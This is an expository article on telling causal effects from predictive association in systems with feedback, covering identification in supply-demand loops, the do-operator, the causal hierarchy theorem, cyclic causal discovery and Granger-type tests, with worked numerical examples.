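# Telling causal influence from predictive association in systems with feedback

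## Prediction, causation and feedback

In a market, a higher price leads buyers to buy less and sellers to offer more, and the amounts people want to buy and sell in turn move the price. A feedback loop is a chain of influence that starts at a variable and returns to it. They are also common outside economics. Blood glucose triggers the release of insulin, which lowers blood glucose. Predators reduce the number of prey, which leaves less food and eventually fewer predators.

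People can usually forecast a system with feedback from patterns in its records. For example, a merchant who knows today's price can better predict today's sales. Two variables have a predictive association when knowing one improves a forecast of the other, whatever the reason. The causal question here is what would happen to sales if somebody changed the price. In a feedback loop, the sales forecast from a price can differ greatly from the sales that would result from setting that price, because the records reflect both the effect of price on sales and the effect of sales on price.

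### Price and quantity in a market

Economists describe a market with a demand curve, which gives the amount buyers would take at each price, and a supply curve, which gives the amount sellers would offer. The price settles where the curves cross, so each year contributes one price and one quantity. Baumol (1965), in *The Empirical Determination of Demand Relationships*, pointed out that an observer can be sure of only one point on any demand curve, since the whole curve may have moved before the second observation. If only the supply curve moved over twenty years, the twenty points would lie along the demand curve. If only the demand curve moved, they would lie along the supply curve. Usually both move, so the points follow neither curve.

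The American economist Henry Moore ran into this difficulty in 1914. He fitted lines to past prices and outputs of several goods and found that the line for pig iron sloped upwards, with higher prices in years of higher output. Moore took this for a new type of demand curve. In a 1915 review, the American economist Philip Wright suggested that Moore had found the supply curve, traced out by shifts in demand (Stock and Trebbi, 2003, *Who Invented Instrumental Variable Regression?*). Rainfall, the main source of fluctuations in Moore's book, affects the supply of crops, so a line through crop prices and harvests may well lie close to the demand curve. But rainfall also affects business conditions, and through them the demand for iron.

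Wright then imagined ironmasters who believed in Moore's line and doubled or quadrupled their output in the hope of higher prices. "I fear that thereafter Professor Moore would not stand high as a prophet", he wrote (reprinted in Abbring, Chernozhukov and Fernández-Val, 2025, *Philip G. Wright, directed acyclic graphs, and instrumental variables*). Moore's defence was that the fitted lines described the changes society was actually undergoing and so were the better tool for prediction. That is reasonable for a forecaster who leaves the market alone, because high output will go on accompanying high prices as long as business conditions keep moving the demand for iron as before. The line stops predicting prices when the ironmasters act on it, because output then rises for a reason that was absent from Moore's records.

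Few people noticed Wright's argument, or an earlier one that Lenoir had published in French in 1913. Economists did read Working's 1927 paper, *What Do Statistical "Demand Curves" Show?*. Working concluded that the fitted line approximates whichever of the demand and supply curves varies less, and that it may match the slope of neither curve.

### The parts of a loop

Let X be the price and Y the quantity, each measured as a departure from its average. A simple model of the market has two equations:

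X = aY + U

Y = bX + V

The first equation is the supply curve, rearranged to give the price at which sellers will supply the quantity Y. The second is the demand curve. The noise terms U and V stand for everything else that affects the price sellers require and the amount buyers want.

Each of these is a structural equation. It gives the value of one variable in terms of its direct causes and a noise term, and the modeller assumes that it still holds when someone changes the other equations. Without that assumption, the pair would only summarise past data. The economist Trygve Haavelmo called this property autonomy and made it central to *The Probability Approach in Econometrics* (1944).

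X influences Y directly when X appears in Y's structural equation. The influence is indirect when it passes through another variable in the model, as when rainfall changes the price of wheat by changing the harvest. Whether an influence counts as direct therefore depends on which variables the modeller includes. When X and Y affect each other, directly or indirectly, their influence is reciprocal and always forms a loop.

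A hidden common cause is an unmeasured variable that affects both variables of interest. A hot summer might swell the apple crop and make people thirstier for cider, which would affect both its price and its sales. If nobody recorded the temperature, the resulting pattern would look much like an effect of one on the other. Ni (2026) observes in *Causal Discovery beyond Conditional Independence* that the same association can come from a direct effect, a hidden common cause or a feedback loop at equilibrium.

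Equilibrium is the state a loop settles into when its inputs stay constant. The two equations above have no dates and describe X and Y at equilibrium. Over time, this week's price affects next week's sales, which affect the price the week after. Giving every variable a date turns the loop into a chain in which nothing is its own cause. *Cyclic Causal Structures*, a draft textbook chapter, describes this as unrolling the loop in time.

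The unrolled version also makes clear when a loop settles at all. Suppose each step takes a week and a disturbance raises X by one unit. Y then changes by b, and X changes again by ab. If ab lies between −1 and 1, each return is smaller than the last and the pair approaches

X = (U + aV)/(1 − ab), Y = (V + bU)/(1 − ab).

If ab is, say, −2, these formulas still have a solution on paper, but the weekly process swings further and further away from it.

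An equilibrium model thus suits data from a system that settles quickly compared with the gap between measurements. The economist Tjalling Koopmans used a market with instantaneous responses as the first example in *Identification Problems in Economic Model Construction* (1949). He acknowledged in a footnote that most farm products do not behave this way, since growers respond to a price only after a delay. The gathering of wild fruit came closer to an instantaneous response. Haavelmo raised the possibility that a buyer who has adjusted to a new price may "see things differently" from the new position, so that the demand schedule depends on the path the buyer has taken. Past pairs of price and quantity would then not lie on a fixed curve, even if only supply had shifted.

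### Seeing and setting

A barometer reading falls before a storm because low air pressure moves the needle and also brings the storm. A person who sees a low reading has good reason to expect bad weather. A person who pushes the needle down by hand has no such reason. In symbols,

P(storm | barometer low) > P(storm | do(barometer low)) = P(storm).

The expression on the left is the chance of a storm on occasions when the barometer happened to be low. All the ordinary causes were at work on those occasions, including the low pressure that moved the needle. The term with "do" refers to an intervention. The operation do(X=x) sets X to the value x from outside by replacing X's structural equation with X = x and leaving every other equation unchanged. For the barometer, this removes the equation that ties the needle to the air pressure. The needle is not a cause of the storm, so setting it does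 not change the chance of a storm.

The same operation works when X and Y affect each other. The intervention do(X=x) removes the supply equation and leaves only Y = bx + V. For example, an agency could fix the price at x and sell as much as buyers want. Each unit it added to the price would change the average quantity by b. This is the one-way effect of X on Y, the change in Y per unit change in X when X is set from outside and Y cannot affect it.

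What an observer sees is different, and Haavelmo worked out how different in a 1943 article on simultaneous equations. Bjerkholt (2010), in *The “Meteorological” and the “Engineering” Type of Econometric Inference*, reprints the result. With the letters arranged as above (Haavelmo's a and b are the other way round), and with U and V independent and normally distributed, the slope of the line that best predicts Y from an observed X is

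[b Var(U) + a Var(V)] / [Var(U) + a² Var(V)].

If quantity has no influence on price, a is zero and the expression reduces to b, so observing a price and setting it give the same prediction. The same holds if demand never shifts, because Var(V) is then zero. If supply never shifts, Var(U) is zero and the expression becomes 1/a, the slope of the supply curve. Otherwise the observed slope is a mix of b and 1/a that depends on the relative size of the two noise terms. This is Working's conclusion in algebraic form. It also explains Moore's pig iron result, because the observed slope can have either sign when b is negative and a is positive.

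Haavelmo's article ended with an example in which a government sets the level of income. In its small model of an economy, consumption depends on income, and income is the sum of consumption and investment, so each affects the other. If the government adjusts its own spending to keep income at a chosen level, the equation that used to determine income no longer constrains anything, and planners can predict average consumption from the consumption equation alone. Regressing consumption on income in the old records would give the wrong figure. In 1941 Jakob Marschak, an economist who corresponded with Haavelmo about the article, had already distinguished "meteorological" inference, which forecasts events that nobody controls, from "engineering" inference, which estimates the effect of a policy. Haavelmo contrasted the experiments that economists would like to make with those that Nature produces,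 "which we merely watch as passive observers". Most economic theories call for data from the first kind of experiment, but economists mostly have data from the second.

Judea Pearl, a computer scientist, traces the idea from there to the do-operator in *Trygve Haavelmo and the Emergence of Causal Calculus* (2014). Haavelmo had added an adjustable term to an equation to hold a variable fixed. In 1960 Robert Strotz and Herman Wold deleted the equation instead, and Pearl later supplied the notation and a set of rules for reasoning with it. The idea was slow to gain acceptance. In 1992 the economist Arthur Goldberger maintained that bX was the expected value of Y if X were fixed, and the statistician Nanny Wermuth replied that it could not be, because bX differs from the expected value of Y given X. Both quoted Haavelmo, but without separate symbols for observing X and setting X, it was hard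 for either to state what the other had got right.

The economist Robert Lucas argued in 1976 that people change their behaviour when a policy changes. If so, an intervention do(X=x) on one equation in a feedback loop may alter the others too. Pearl replies that the investigator has then described the wrong intervention and should replace every equation that the policy affects. This is logically sound, but it demands a lot of the investigator, who must know the policy's side effects before the model can predict its results.

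The other objection is to the acyclic graphs used in much of the modern theory, in which arrows run from causes to effects and never lead back to their starting point. Heckman and Pinto (2013), in *Causal Analysis after Haavelmo*, argue that such graphs cannot in general handle simultaneous causes, whereas Haavelmo's approach can. The criticism applies to the standard graphical rules, which assume that there are no cycles, but not to replacing an equation, a method Haavelmo applied to a loop from the beginning. Abbring and colleagues add that cycles cause no problems if they are defined properly, and that Philip Wright's 1928 diagram avoided them by treating the unobserved shifts in demand and supply as the causes of price and quantity.

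### What "identified" means

A planner needs to know b, but Koopmans explained why it can be impossible to recover b from past prices and sales, even with an unlimited number of observations.

In Koopmans's example, someone who knows the true demand and supply equations sets out to deceive others about them. This person multiplies the demand equation by two thirds and the supply equation by one third, adds them, and presents the sum as the demand equation. A mixture in other proportions serves as the supply equation. Every pair of price and quantity that satisfies the true equations also satisfies the false ones, which have the same form. If the false demand curve still slopes down and the false supply curve still slopes up, no statistical analysis of the records will reveal the deception.

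A quantity is identified when the kind of data available, together with the stated assumptions, determines it uniquely. This does not depend on sample size. In Ni's version of the definition, which is easy to apply, a quantity is identified if it has the same value in every model that satisfies the assumptions and would generate the same distribution of observations as the true model.

More data of the same kind cannot distinguish the true equations from the fraudulent ones, because both imply the same pattern of variation in price and quantity. More market records would narrow the error bars around the slope of the fitted line but leave the slope of the demand curve as uncertain as before.

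Identification depends on the assumptions as well as the data. Koopmans noted that an investigator who knew that the shifts in demand and supply were independent could detect that mixtures had replaced the true equations, because the shifts in the mixed equations would generally not be independent. But independence alone does not identify the two-equation model. Marschak found in 1943 that the method of maximum likelihood, which chooses the values that make the data most probable, gave only one equation linking a and b, so it could not determine either. If rainfall shifts supply but does not enter the demand equation, any mixture of the two equations would include rainfall and so could not be the demand equation. The demand curve is then identified. Data can also identify some quantities in a model but not others. In another of Koopmans's examples, where demand depends on this year's income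 and last year's, the records determine the relative importance of the two incomes but not the effect of price. A wrong assumption can also identify a quantity, but the single answer it gives is false.

Two models of a feedback loop that generate identical observational data may still imply different results for the intervention do(X=x), because the intervention removes the equation for X, which had helped to hide the difference between them. Anyone studying a loop therefore has to first identify the models that would fit all the data observation could ever provide, and then find an intervention whose result would differ under each of them, so that the result rules out all but one.

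## Testing whether observation could answer the question

An investigator can check whether an effect is identified before collecting any data. To show that it is not, the investigator needs only two models that produce the same distribution of observations but predict different results for the intervention. Showing that it is identified takes more work, because the investigator must show that all models producing the same distribution predict the same result.

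### Five models of the same data

The market loop, X = aY + U and Y = bX + V, is simple enough to check by hand. Let U and V be independent and normally distributed (Gaussian), with mean zero. At equilibrium X = (U + aV)/(1 − ab) and Y = (V + bU)/(1 − ab). Each is a weighted sum of two independent noises, so

Var(X) = [Var(U) + a² Var(V)] / (1 − ab)²

Var(Y) = [b² Var(U) + Var(V)] / (1 − ab)²

Cov(X, Y) = [b Var(U) + a Var(V)] / (1 − ab)²

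Regressing Y on X gives the slope Cov(X, Y)/Var(X). Because Y = bX + V, this slope equals b + Cov(X, V)/Var(X), which is b only if X and V are uncorrelated. In the loop they are correlated whenever a is not zero, because a positive V raises Y, which moves X, which moves Y again. Ni gives their covariance as a Var(V)/(1 − ab). Inspecting the residuals does not reveal this correlation, because least squares always makes them uncorrelated with X.

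Now suppose that the records show a variance of 1 for X, a variance of 1 for Y and a covariance of 0.5. The regression slope is 0.5. To find every model that fits, it is easiest to work backwards. Any choice of a and b implies the noises U = X − aY and V = Y − bX. These have to be independent, so their covariance must be zero:

0.5 − a − b + 0.5ab = 0, which gives a = (0.5 − b)/(1 − 0.5b).

The noise variances follow as Var(U) = 1 − a + a² and Var(V) = 1 − b + b². Neither can fall below 0.75, so they are always legitimate variances. Every value of b except 2, where the formula divides by zero, therefore gives a complete model that fits the records exactly. The formula is the single equation linking a and b that Marschak ran into in 1943. Here are five of its solutions:

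| a (effect of Y on X) | b (effect of X on Y) | Var(U) | Var(V) | Average Y after do(X=1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.75 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.268 | 0.268 | 0.804 | 0.804 | 0.268 |
| −0.5 | 0.8 | 1.75 | 0.84 | 0.8 |
| 0.8 | −0.5 | 0.84 | 1.75 | −0.5 |

The model with a = −0.5 and b = 0.8 is a good test of the arithmetic. Since (1 − ab)² = 1.4² = 1.96, the variance of X is (1.75 + 0.25 × 0.84)/1.96 = 1, the variance of Y is (0.64 × 1.75 + 0.84)/1.96 = 1, and the covariance is (0.8 × 1.75 − 0.5 × 0.84)/1.96 = 0.5.

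In the top row, X affects Y but Y does not affect X, so the regression slope is right. In the second row, only Y affects X. The other three rows are feedback loops. In the third, X and Y raise each other. In the fourth, X raises Y while Y lowers X. In the bottom row, X lowers Y while Y raises X, as in an ordinary market.

All five models predict the same observations. In each of them, Y averages 0.5 on occasions when X happens to be 1. A Gaussian distribution is fully described by its means, variances and covariances, so no other feature of the data, such as a bend in the scatter plot or an excess of extreme values, could distinguish the models. (Non-Gaussian noise does leave other features that can help distinguish models.) But under do(X=1) the average of Y is b, which is positive in three of the models, zero in one and negative in one. A planner who raised the price by one unit based on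 these records could see sales rise by 0.8 or fall by 0.5.

Assuming that the market is stable narrows the range a little. A market that adjusts step by step settles only if ab is between −1 and 1, which for these records happens exactly when b is between −1 and 1. Ni shows that the requirement is weaker for a system that adjusts continuously, and here it allows any b below 2. If we also assume from economic theory that buyers always buy less at a higher price, b is between −1 and 0, and a is between 0.5 and 1. The records then limit only the size of the effect, since its sign comes from the theory.

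### Counting unknowns and equations

The model has four unknowns: a, b, Var(U) and Var(V). The records give only three equations, one for each of the two variances and one for the covariance, so the solutions form a curve. The five models are points on that curve.

The free unknown has a geometric explanation. If we rescale two independent Gaussian noises to have equal variance and plot them against each other, they form a circular cloud that looks the same after any rotation. The rotated axes define another pair of independent Gaussian noises, which could have produced the same X and Y with different values of a and b. Dadgostari and Nazemi (2026) prove more generally, in *Equilibrium Causal Games*, that variances and covariances determine a Gaussian loop only up to a rotation of its noises. The effects of the variables on each other generally change with the rotation. The shortage of equations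 grows quickly with the number of variables. If each of n variables may affect every other, there are n² unknowns and n(n + 1)/2 equations, so ten variables give 100 unknowns and 55 equations.

An experiment on X supplies the information that observation lacks in the two-variable loop. If X is held at 1 so that Y cannot change it, Y averages b. Changing X while Y can still affect it would measure a different quantity. Once b is known, the formula gives a, and the two noise variances follow.

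A hidden common cause makes U and V correlated, so their covariance becomes a fifth unknown, and there are still only three equations. The formula for a no longer holds, because it required U and V to be uncorrelated. Any a and b now fit the data, as long as ab is not 1, because the investigator can compute the noises as X − aY and Y − bX and attribute any covariance between them to the common cause. With a = b = 0, for example, neither variable affects the other and the common cause accounts for the whole association. With a = 0 and b = −3, X strongly reduces Y even though the two rise together in the records.

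The experiment on X still determines b here, but it no longer determines a. If it finds b = 0.5, a could be 0 with no common cause, or 0.5 with a common cause that pushes X and Y in opposite directions and gives U and V a covariance of −0.375. A second experiment, which sets Y and records X, determines a. The covariance of the noises can then be calculated from the original records.

Counting equations and unknowns would have missed this, because the experiment on X brings the total to five equations for five unknowns, but one of the equations is redundant. The experiment supplies two new numbers, the average of Y and its variance around that average. The variance should equal Var(V), which, once b is known, can already be calculated from the old records as 1 − b + b². If the measured variance differed from that value, it would suggest that the equation for Y changed when somebody took control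 of X, or that it was never linear.

Hyttinen and colleagues worked out in 2012 which experiments are enough for linear loops with hidden common causes. For every pair of variables, one experiment must set the first and let the second respond, and another must do the reverse. Dadgostari and Nazemi call this the pair condition. X and Y alone require two experiments. In larger systems, an experimenter can cover many pairs at once by setting several variables together.

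### The causal hierarchy theorem

The problem does not depend on linear relationships or Gaussian noise. Ni describes a construction for categorical variables. Suppose the records give the frequency of every combination of X and Y. One model draws X according to its overall frequencies, then draws Y according to the frequencies observed alongside that X. A second model draws Y first and then X in the same way. Both reproduce the table of frequencies exactly. If X and Y are associated, setting X changes Y only in the model that draws X first. At least one model must therefore be wrong about the intervention, whatever the real mechanism is, even if it is a feedback loop.

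Elias Bareinboim and colleagues prove a much more general result in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*. They sort questions into three layers: seeing (observing X), doing (setting X), and imagining (asking what would have happened to particular cases if something had been different).

In one invented population, a quarter of people have a natural resistance to a disease. A drug helps resistant patients and harms everyone else. Doctors mostly prescribe it to patients with high blood pressure, and in this population only resistant people have high blood pressure. Of the patients who take the drug, 74% survive, against 32% of those who do not. But if officials gave the drug to everybody, only 25% would survive, and if they gave it to nobody, 40% would. A third-layer question is whether an untreated patient who died would have lived with the drug. In the model, the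 chance is about 2%, but no experiment could measure it directly, since nobody can treat the same patient again after death.

The causal hierarchy theorem states that the answers in one layer almost never determine all the answers in the next. For almost every model of a given set of variables, with hidden causes allowed, another model has the same distribution of observations but predicts a different result for at least one intervention. Likewise, two models can predict the same results for every possible experiment but differ on what would have happened to particular cases.

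"Almost" here means that the exceptions have measure zero, so a model drawn at random from a smooth distribution over all the models would have zero chance of being an exception. *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (Ibeling and Icard, 2021) proves a related result, with a different notion of smallness, that holds even when the order of the variables in time is known.

For two yes-or-no variables, observational records can rule out some sizes of effect, but without further assumptions they can never establish the effect's direction. In the drug example, 29% of patients took the drug, and 21.5% of all patients took it and survived. The records do not show what would have happened to the other 71% if they had taken it. All of them might have died, or all might have lived, so survival with universal treatment could be anywhere from 21.5% to 92.5%. By the same reasoning, survival with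 no treatment could be anywhere from about 23% to 52%. The drug's effect on survival therefore lies between a loss of about 30 percentage points and a gain of about 70. Charles Manski and James Robins derived limits of this kind around 1990. For two yes-or-no variables, the range of possible effects is always 100 points wide and always includes zero.

Observation can still identify an effect under added assumptions, because the theorem concerns the set of all models and an assumption removes some of them. If an investigator knows that quantity does not affect price, then a = 0, and the records from the linear loop give b = 0.5. If the investigator instead knows that the two noises have equal variance, the formula leaves only a = b = 0.268 and a = b = 3.73, and the second loop never settles. The equal-variance assumption needs good justification, though. Ni points out that a change of units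 alters the noise variances, so an assumption that held for tonnes would fail for kilograms.

These assumptions are causal, and the data cannot confirm them, since all five models in the table fit equally well. The philosopher Nancy Cartwright summed up the requirement as "no causes in, no causes out". Arguments about whether an effect is identified should therefore focus mostly on whether the assumptions are true, using knowledge from outside the data. For example, a wine merchant may know that this year's price cannot affect the size of a harvest already in the cellar, and no regression could have established that.

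Bareinboim and colleagues assume finitely many variables, each with finitely many values, and no loops. Allowing loops does not weaken their conclusion, because it only adds models that might fit the observations.

### What conditional independences reveal about loops

Many methods for learning causes from data rely on conditional independence. Two variables are conditionally independent given a third if, once you know the third, learning one doesn't help you predict the other. Each causal graph implies a set of these independences. An algorithm can test which ones hold in the data and discard the graphs that imply a different set.

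When only X and Y are observed, conditional independence cannot show whether X affects Y, Y affects X or both, because the two are associated in all three cases. Mooij, Janzing and colleagues point this out in *On Causal Discovery with Cyclic Additive Noise Models* (2011), and prove that the direction can usually be identified when the relationships are nonlinear and the noise is Gaussian. Their theorem does not cover the loop in the table because linear relationships are among its exceptions.

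Other variables can help rule out causal influence. Suppose that rainfall affects the price of wheat but is independent of the amount sold. If price affected sales, rainfall would affect sales through price. So price does not affect sales, and there is no loop between them. This argument relies on the faithfulness assumption, which is that effects do not cancel exactly. The assumption is riskier in systems with feedback, since some loops exist to cancel disturbances.

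In linear systems, a pattern of independences can even show that a loop is present. Thomas Richardson, a statistician, studied such patterns in the 1990s and wrote the first algorithm that uses them for graphs with loops. Suppose that rainfall R shifts supply, buyers' income I shifts demand, and the two are unrelated:

X = aY + rR + U

Y = bX + sI + V

R and I are independent, and they remain independent given both X and Y. From X and Y, we can calculate X − aY, which equals rR + U, and Y − bX, which equals sI + V. The first gives information about rainfall and the second about income, and neither gives information about the other.

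If R and I are each associated with X and with Y whatever else is known, no graph without a loop produces this pattern. In such a graph, R and I would each have to cause X or share a hidden cause with it. Knowing X would then make R and I dependent, much as a high price in a year of good rain suggests that incomes were high.

The pattern still does not show whether rainfall directly shifts X or Y. Solving the supply equation for Y and the demand equation for X gives another loop with the same distribution, in which rainfall shifts Y, income shifts X, the effect of X on Y is 1/a and the effect of Y on X is 1/b. If a is −0.5 and b is 0.8, the effect of X on Y is 0.8 in the original loop and −2 in the other. Assuming that the market settles step by step removes the ambiguity, because the product of the two effects must then lie between −1 and 1. That product is ab in one loop and 1/(ab) in the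 other, so only one of the loops can meet this condition.

The pattern can fail in nonlinear systems. If rainfall changed how strongly quantity affects price, and income changed how strongly price affects quantity, R and I would generally be dependent given X and Y. Peter Spirtes noticed this problem in the mid-1990s. Later researchers replaced the usual rule for reading independences from a graph with a more cautious one that also holds for a wide class of nonlinear loops. Under this rule, conditioning on other variables never makes two members of the same loop independent.

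Mooij and Claassen (2020), in *Constraint-Based Causal Discovery using Partial Ancestral Graphs in the presence of Cycles*, used the cautious rule to prove that Fast Causal Inference, a standard algorithm that allows for hidden common causes, gives correct output for systems with loops even though it was designed for systems without them. The proof assumes that the equations always have a unique solution and that no independences arise from cancellation. An earlier algorithm built for loops could handle only five to seven variables in practice, whereas Fast Causal Inference can handle hundreds or thousands if each has few direct causes.

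The proof replaces each loop with a group of variables that are all connected to one another but contain no loop, which leaves the independences unchanged. The method can therefore never confirm that a loop exists, since a graph without that loop always fits the tests equally well. It can rule some loops out. Anything that affects one member of a loop affects the rest, so the members share all their outside causes. If a third variable's links to X and to Y differ in the algorithm's output, X and Y are not on the same loop. In one of Mooij and Claassen's examples, this leaves four variables that might belong to a loop and rules out every other pair.

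### Loops in summaries of time series

Records over time let an investigator unroll a feedback loop into a graph with a separate node for each series at each date, but the investigator must know that graph to use it. Epidemiologists often know that one thing affects another without knowing how long the effect takes. They can then draw a summary causal graph, which has one node for each series and an arrow from X to Y if X at any time affects Y at the same time or later. If Y also affects X at some time, the summary graph contains a loop even though the unrolled graph does not.

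In *Identifying Macro Conditional Independencies and Macro Total Effects in Summary Causal Graphs*, Ferreira and Assaad (2024) study the effect of one whole series, X, on another, Y, such as the effect of the COVID-19 epidemic on the flu epidemic. The effect is the distribution of every value of Y when someone sets every value of X. They prove that, for someone who knows only the summary graph, observation does not identify this effect if X and Y lie on a common loop in that graph.

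Their theorem is broader than that. It treats any two series on the same loop as though a hidden common cause linked them. If the altered graph contains a hedge for the effect of X on Y, the effect is not identified. A hedge is a graph pattern that Ilya Shpitser and Judea Pearl linked to non-identification in 2006. A loop between X and some third series can therefore be enough to prevent identification.

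The obstacle is that the summary leaves open which way the influence runs within a single time step. If the summary shows X and Y affecting each other, then on a given day X might affect Y, or Y might affect X. These possibilities correspond to the models in the top two rows of the table. The result therefore depends on what the investigator knows. If the investigator also knew that every effect took at least one time step, and that there were no hidden common causes, each day's Y would depend only on earlier days. The effect of X could then be calculated one day at a time.

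Some narrower questions can be answered without that knowledge. Assaad and colleagues showed in another 2024 paper that the effect of X at one time on Y at the next can be identified when the two series affect each other, as long as neither is on any other loop and there are no hidden common causes. Ferreira and Assaad note that finding a hedge proves that the effect is not identified, but finding none does not prove that it is. They also assume many parallel records, for example from different regions, that run from the start of the process, but few epidemics have records that begin with the first case.

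*Partitioning Time in Target Trial Emulation* (Tankpinou Zoumenou, Ferreira and colleagues, 2026) applies the theorem to medical records that researchers use to imitate a randomised trial. Researchers divide the follow-up period into intervals and record each patient's treatment, test results and outcome in each. If the intervals are a year long, a diabetes drug can lower a patient's blood sugar and the lower reading can change the prescription within the same interval. The treatment and the test result are then in a loop, and the treatment's effect is not identified. A loop involving only the outcome and the test results does not prevent identification. The right interval length depends on the illness. A day may be too long in intensive care, where doctors can change a treatment within hours in response to its effects.

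Long intervals between observations can also leave the treatment poorly defined. Suppose a six-month study records only that a patient took a drug for three months. The patient could have taken it in the first three months or the last three. The two schedules would probably affect a final blood test differently, so "the effect of three months of treatment" has no single value.

Even with short intervals, researchers must decide whether treatment or outcome comes first within each one. Tankpinou Zoumenou and colleagues simulated 1,000 datasets of 1,000 patients in which treatment came first and raised survival by 16.1 percentage points. A standard method that assumes the outcome comes first underestimated the gain by 9.8 points. A version that assumes treatment comes first showed no detectable bias, but it was biased by 1.6 points on data in which the outcome came first.

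Shorter intervals also complicate the analysis, which has to account for each patient's history. A yes-or-no test recorded daily for thirty days can produce about a billion different histories. Researchers can reduce the number by assuming, for example, that a test result affects treatment for only a few days, but that is another causal assumption that needs support from medical knowledge.

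## What predictive tests over time do and do not show

Dated records give the order of prices and sales, and next week's sales cannot change this week's price. Suppose that price affects sales a week later, sales do not affect price, and neither series depends on its own past values. This week's price then helps to forecast next week's sales, but this week's sales do not help to forecast next week's price. If only sales affect price, the pattern reverses. A forecaster can therefore use dated records to distinguish these two models, which could fit the same undated data equally well.

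Most series do have memory, however, so a delayed correlation is weak evidence of influence. Suppose high sales raise the following week's price and busy weeks tend to follow busy weeks. A high price this week then tends to precede high sales next week even if price has no effect on sales, because last week's high sales contributed to both. In some systems, delayed correlations can't show the direction of influence. Del Tatto, Banerjee and colleagues (2025) point out in *Towards a robust approach to infer causality in molecular systems* that molecules at thermal equilibrium have the same statistics whether time runs forwards or backwards. The correlation between X now and Y later must then equal the correlation between Y now and X later.

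In 1969 the economist Clive Granger proposed testing whether the past of X improves a forecast of Y that already uses Y's own past.

### Three measures of predictive association

The usual Granger test compares two regressions:

Y_t = α₁Y_{t−1} + … + α_Q Y_{t−Q} + noise

Y_t = α₁Y_{t−1} + … + α_Q Y_{t−Q} + β₁X_{t−1} + … + β_Q X_{t−Q} + noise

Q is the number of past values the investigator includes. X "Granger-causes" Y if adding past values of X to the regression for Y reduces the variance of the forecast errors. Extra terms never make the fit worse on the data used for fitting, so investigators use a statistical test, usually an F-test, to check whether the improvement is larger than chance would produce. A common measure of the size of the improvement is the logarithm of the ratio of the error variance without X to the error variance with X, which is zero when X does not help.

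Butler, Machlanski and colleagues (2026), in *One Thing Leads to Another*, further require that the improvement persist when the forecaster also has the past of every other recorded series. They note that the test misses slow effects if Q is too small, and that if Q is too large, irrelevant past values add noise that can hide real effects and produce false ones.

Transfer entropy, which Thomas Schreiber introduced in 2000, replaces the variance of the errors with uncertainty. Information theorists measure uncertainty as entropy, in bits, and the outcome of a fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit. With H for entropy,

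transfer entropy from X to Y = H(next Y, given past Y) − H(next Y, given past Y and past X).

Unlike the regressions, transfer entropy can detect nonlinear relationships. Suppose a button toggles a lamp, and a person presses it at random in about half of all minutes. Knowing only whether the button was pressed doesn't help predict whether the lamp is now on, and a linear regression finds no relationship. But the press and the lamp's previous state together determine whether the lamp is on, so the transfer entropy is one bit per minute. When the variables are jointly Gaussian, the two approaches agree, and transfer entropy is half the base-2 logarithm of the ratio of error variances.

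Directed information comes from the theory of communication. James Massey defined it in 1990, building on Hans Marko's earlier work on two-way communication. It applies to whole histories, X₁ to X_n and Y₁ to Y_n:

I(Xⁿ → Yⁿ) = sum over i of I(X₁, …, X_i ; Y_i | Y₁, …, Y_{i−1})

Each term in directed information is the number of bits that X's history up to step i provides about Y_i beyond what Y's own past provides. Mutual information, which measures the total dependence between the histories, has the same form but uses all of X in every term, including values that came after Y_i. Directed information excludes those later values, which in a loop contain information about Y_i because Y_i affected them.

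Massey also proved a conservation law, which Tsur, Sabag and colleagues (2026) set out in *Directed Information*. The mutual information between the histories equals the directed information from X to Y plus the information that past values of Y provide about X. Only the first term includes the association between X_i and Y_i at the same step, which is appropriate if X comes first within each step. If Y comes first, that association belongs to the other direction. Only knowledge from outside the records can settle the order.

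### What Granger claimed for the test

Granger defined a cause as something that happens before its effect and contains information about the effect that no other variable contains. Ideally, an investigator would test whether X causes Y by comparing forecasts of Y based on all the information in the universe with forecasts based on the same information without X. A hidden driver of both would not mislead the investigator, because that information would include it. The practical test uses only the series the investigator recorded, so an unrecorded driver can make X appear to cause Y.

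By 1977 Granger was describing series that pass the test as "temporally related". In his Nobel lecture in December 2003 he said that, once the test spread beyond economics, "many ridiculous papers appeared". According to *Building causation links in stochastic nonlinear systems from data* (Chibbaro, Furtlehner and colleagues, 2025), Granger accepted that the test does not capture every aspect of causality but thought it captures enough to be worth using. Many economists now call the result "predictive causality". A positive result shows that the past of X helps predict Y beyond what the recorded past of Y and of any other included series can predict.

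### How far seeing a history differs from setting it

When two processes affect each other over time and have no hidden common cause, the difference between observing a variable and setting it can be quantified exactly. Tsur and colleagues derive this result from the connection Maxim Raginsky drew between directed information and the do-operator in *Directed Information and Pearl's Causal Calculus* (2011).

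Suppose that X comes first in each step. If somebody sets the whole history of X, the probability of a history of Y is

P(y₁ | x₁) × P(y₂ | y₁, x₁, x₂) × P(y₃ | y₁, y₂, x₁, x₂, x₃) × …

Each factor uses only values that already exist at that step. An observer who sees the history of X can also use later values of X to infer earlier values of Y, so the observer's probabilities differ from those under the intervention.

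To find the difference, write the probability of both histories in two ways. It equals the probability of Y's history under the intervention, multiplied by the probability of each x given the earlier x's and y's. It also equals the probability of Y's history given that the observer saw X's, multiplied by the probability of X's history alone. Dividing one by the other gives

P(Y's history | X's history seen) / P(Y's history | X's history set) = P(each x, given earlier x's and y's) / P(X's history).

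The average logarithm of the right-hand side measures how much Y's past helps predict X beyond what X's own past does. So the average gap between seeing and setting, in bits, equals the information that flows back from Y to X.

Suppose a shop owner tosses a coin on the first morning to decide whether to offer a discount. The day is busy with probability 90% if there is a discount and 10% if there isn't. On the second morning, the owner offers a discount with probability 90% if the first day was busy and 10% if it was quiet. The table compares the chance that the first day was busy according to the records with the chance if somebody else sets the discounts for both days.

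| Discount, day 1 | Discount, day 2 | Share of records | Chance of a busy day 1, seen | Chance of a busy day 1, set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 41% | 98.8% | 90% |
| yes | no | 9% | 50% | 90% |
| no | yes | 9% | 50% | 10% |
| no | no | 41% | 1.2% | 10% |

The second day's discount cannot affect the first day's trade, but in the records it is a strong clue to that trade because the owner set the discount in response to it. The logarithm of the ratio between the last two columns averages 0.21 bits over the records.

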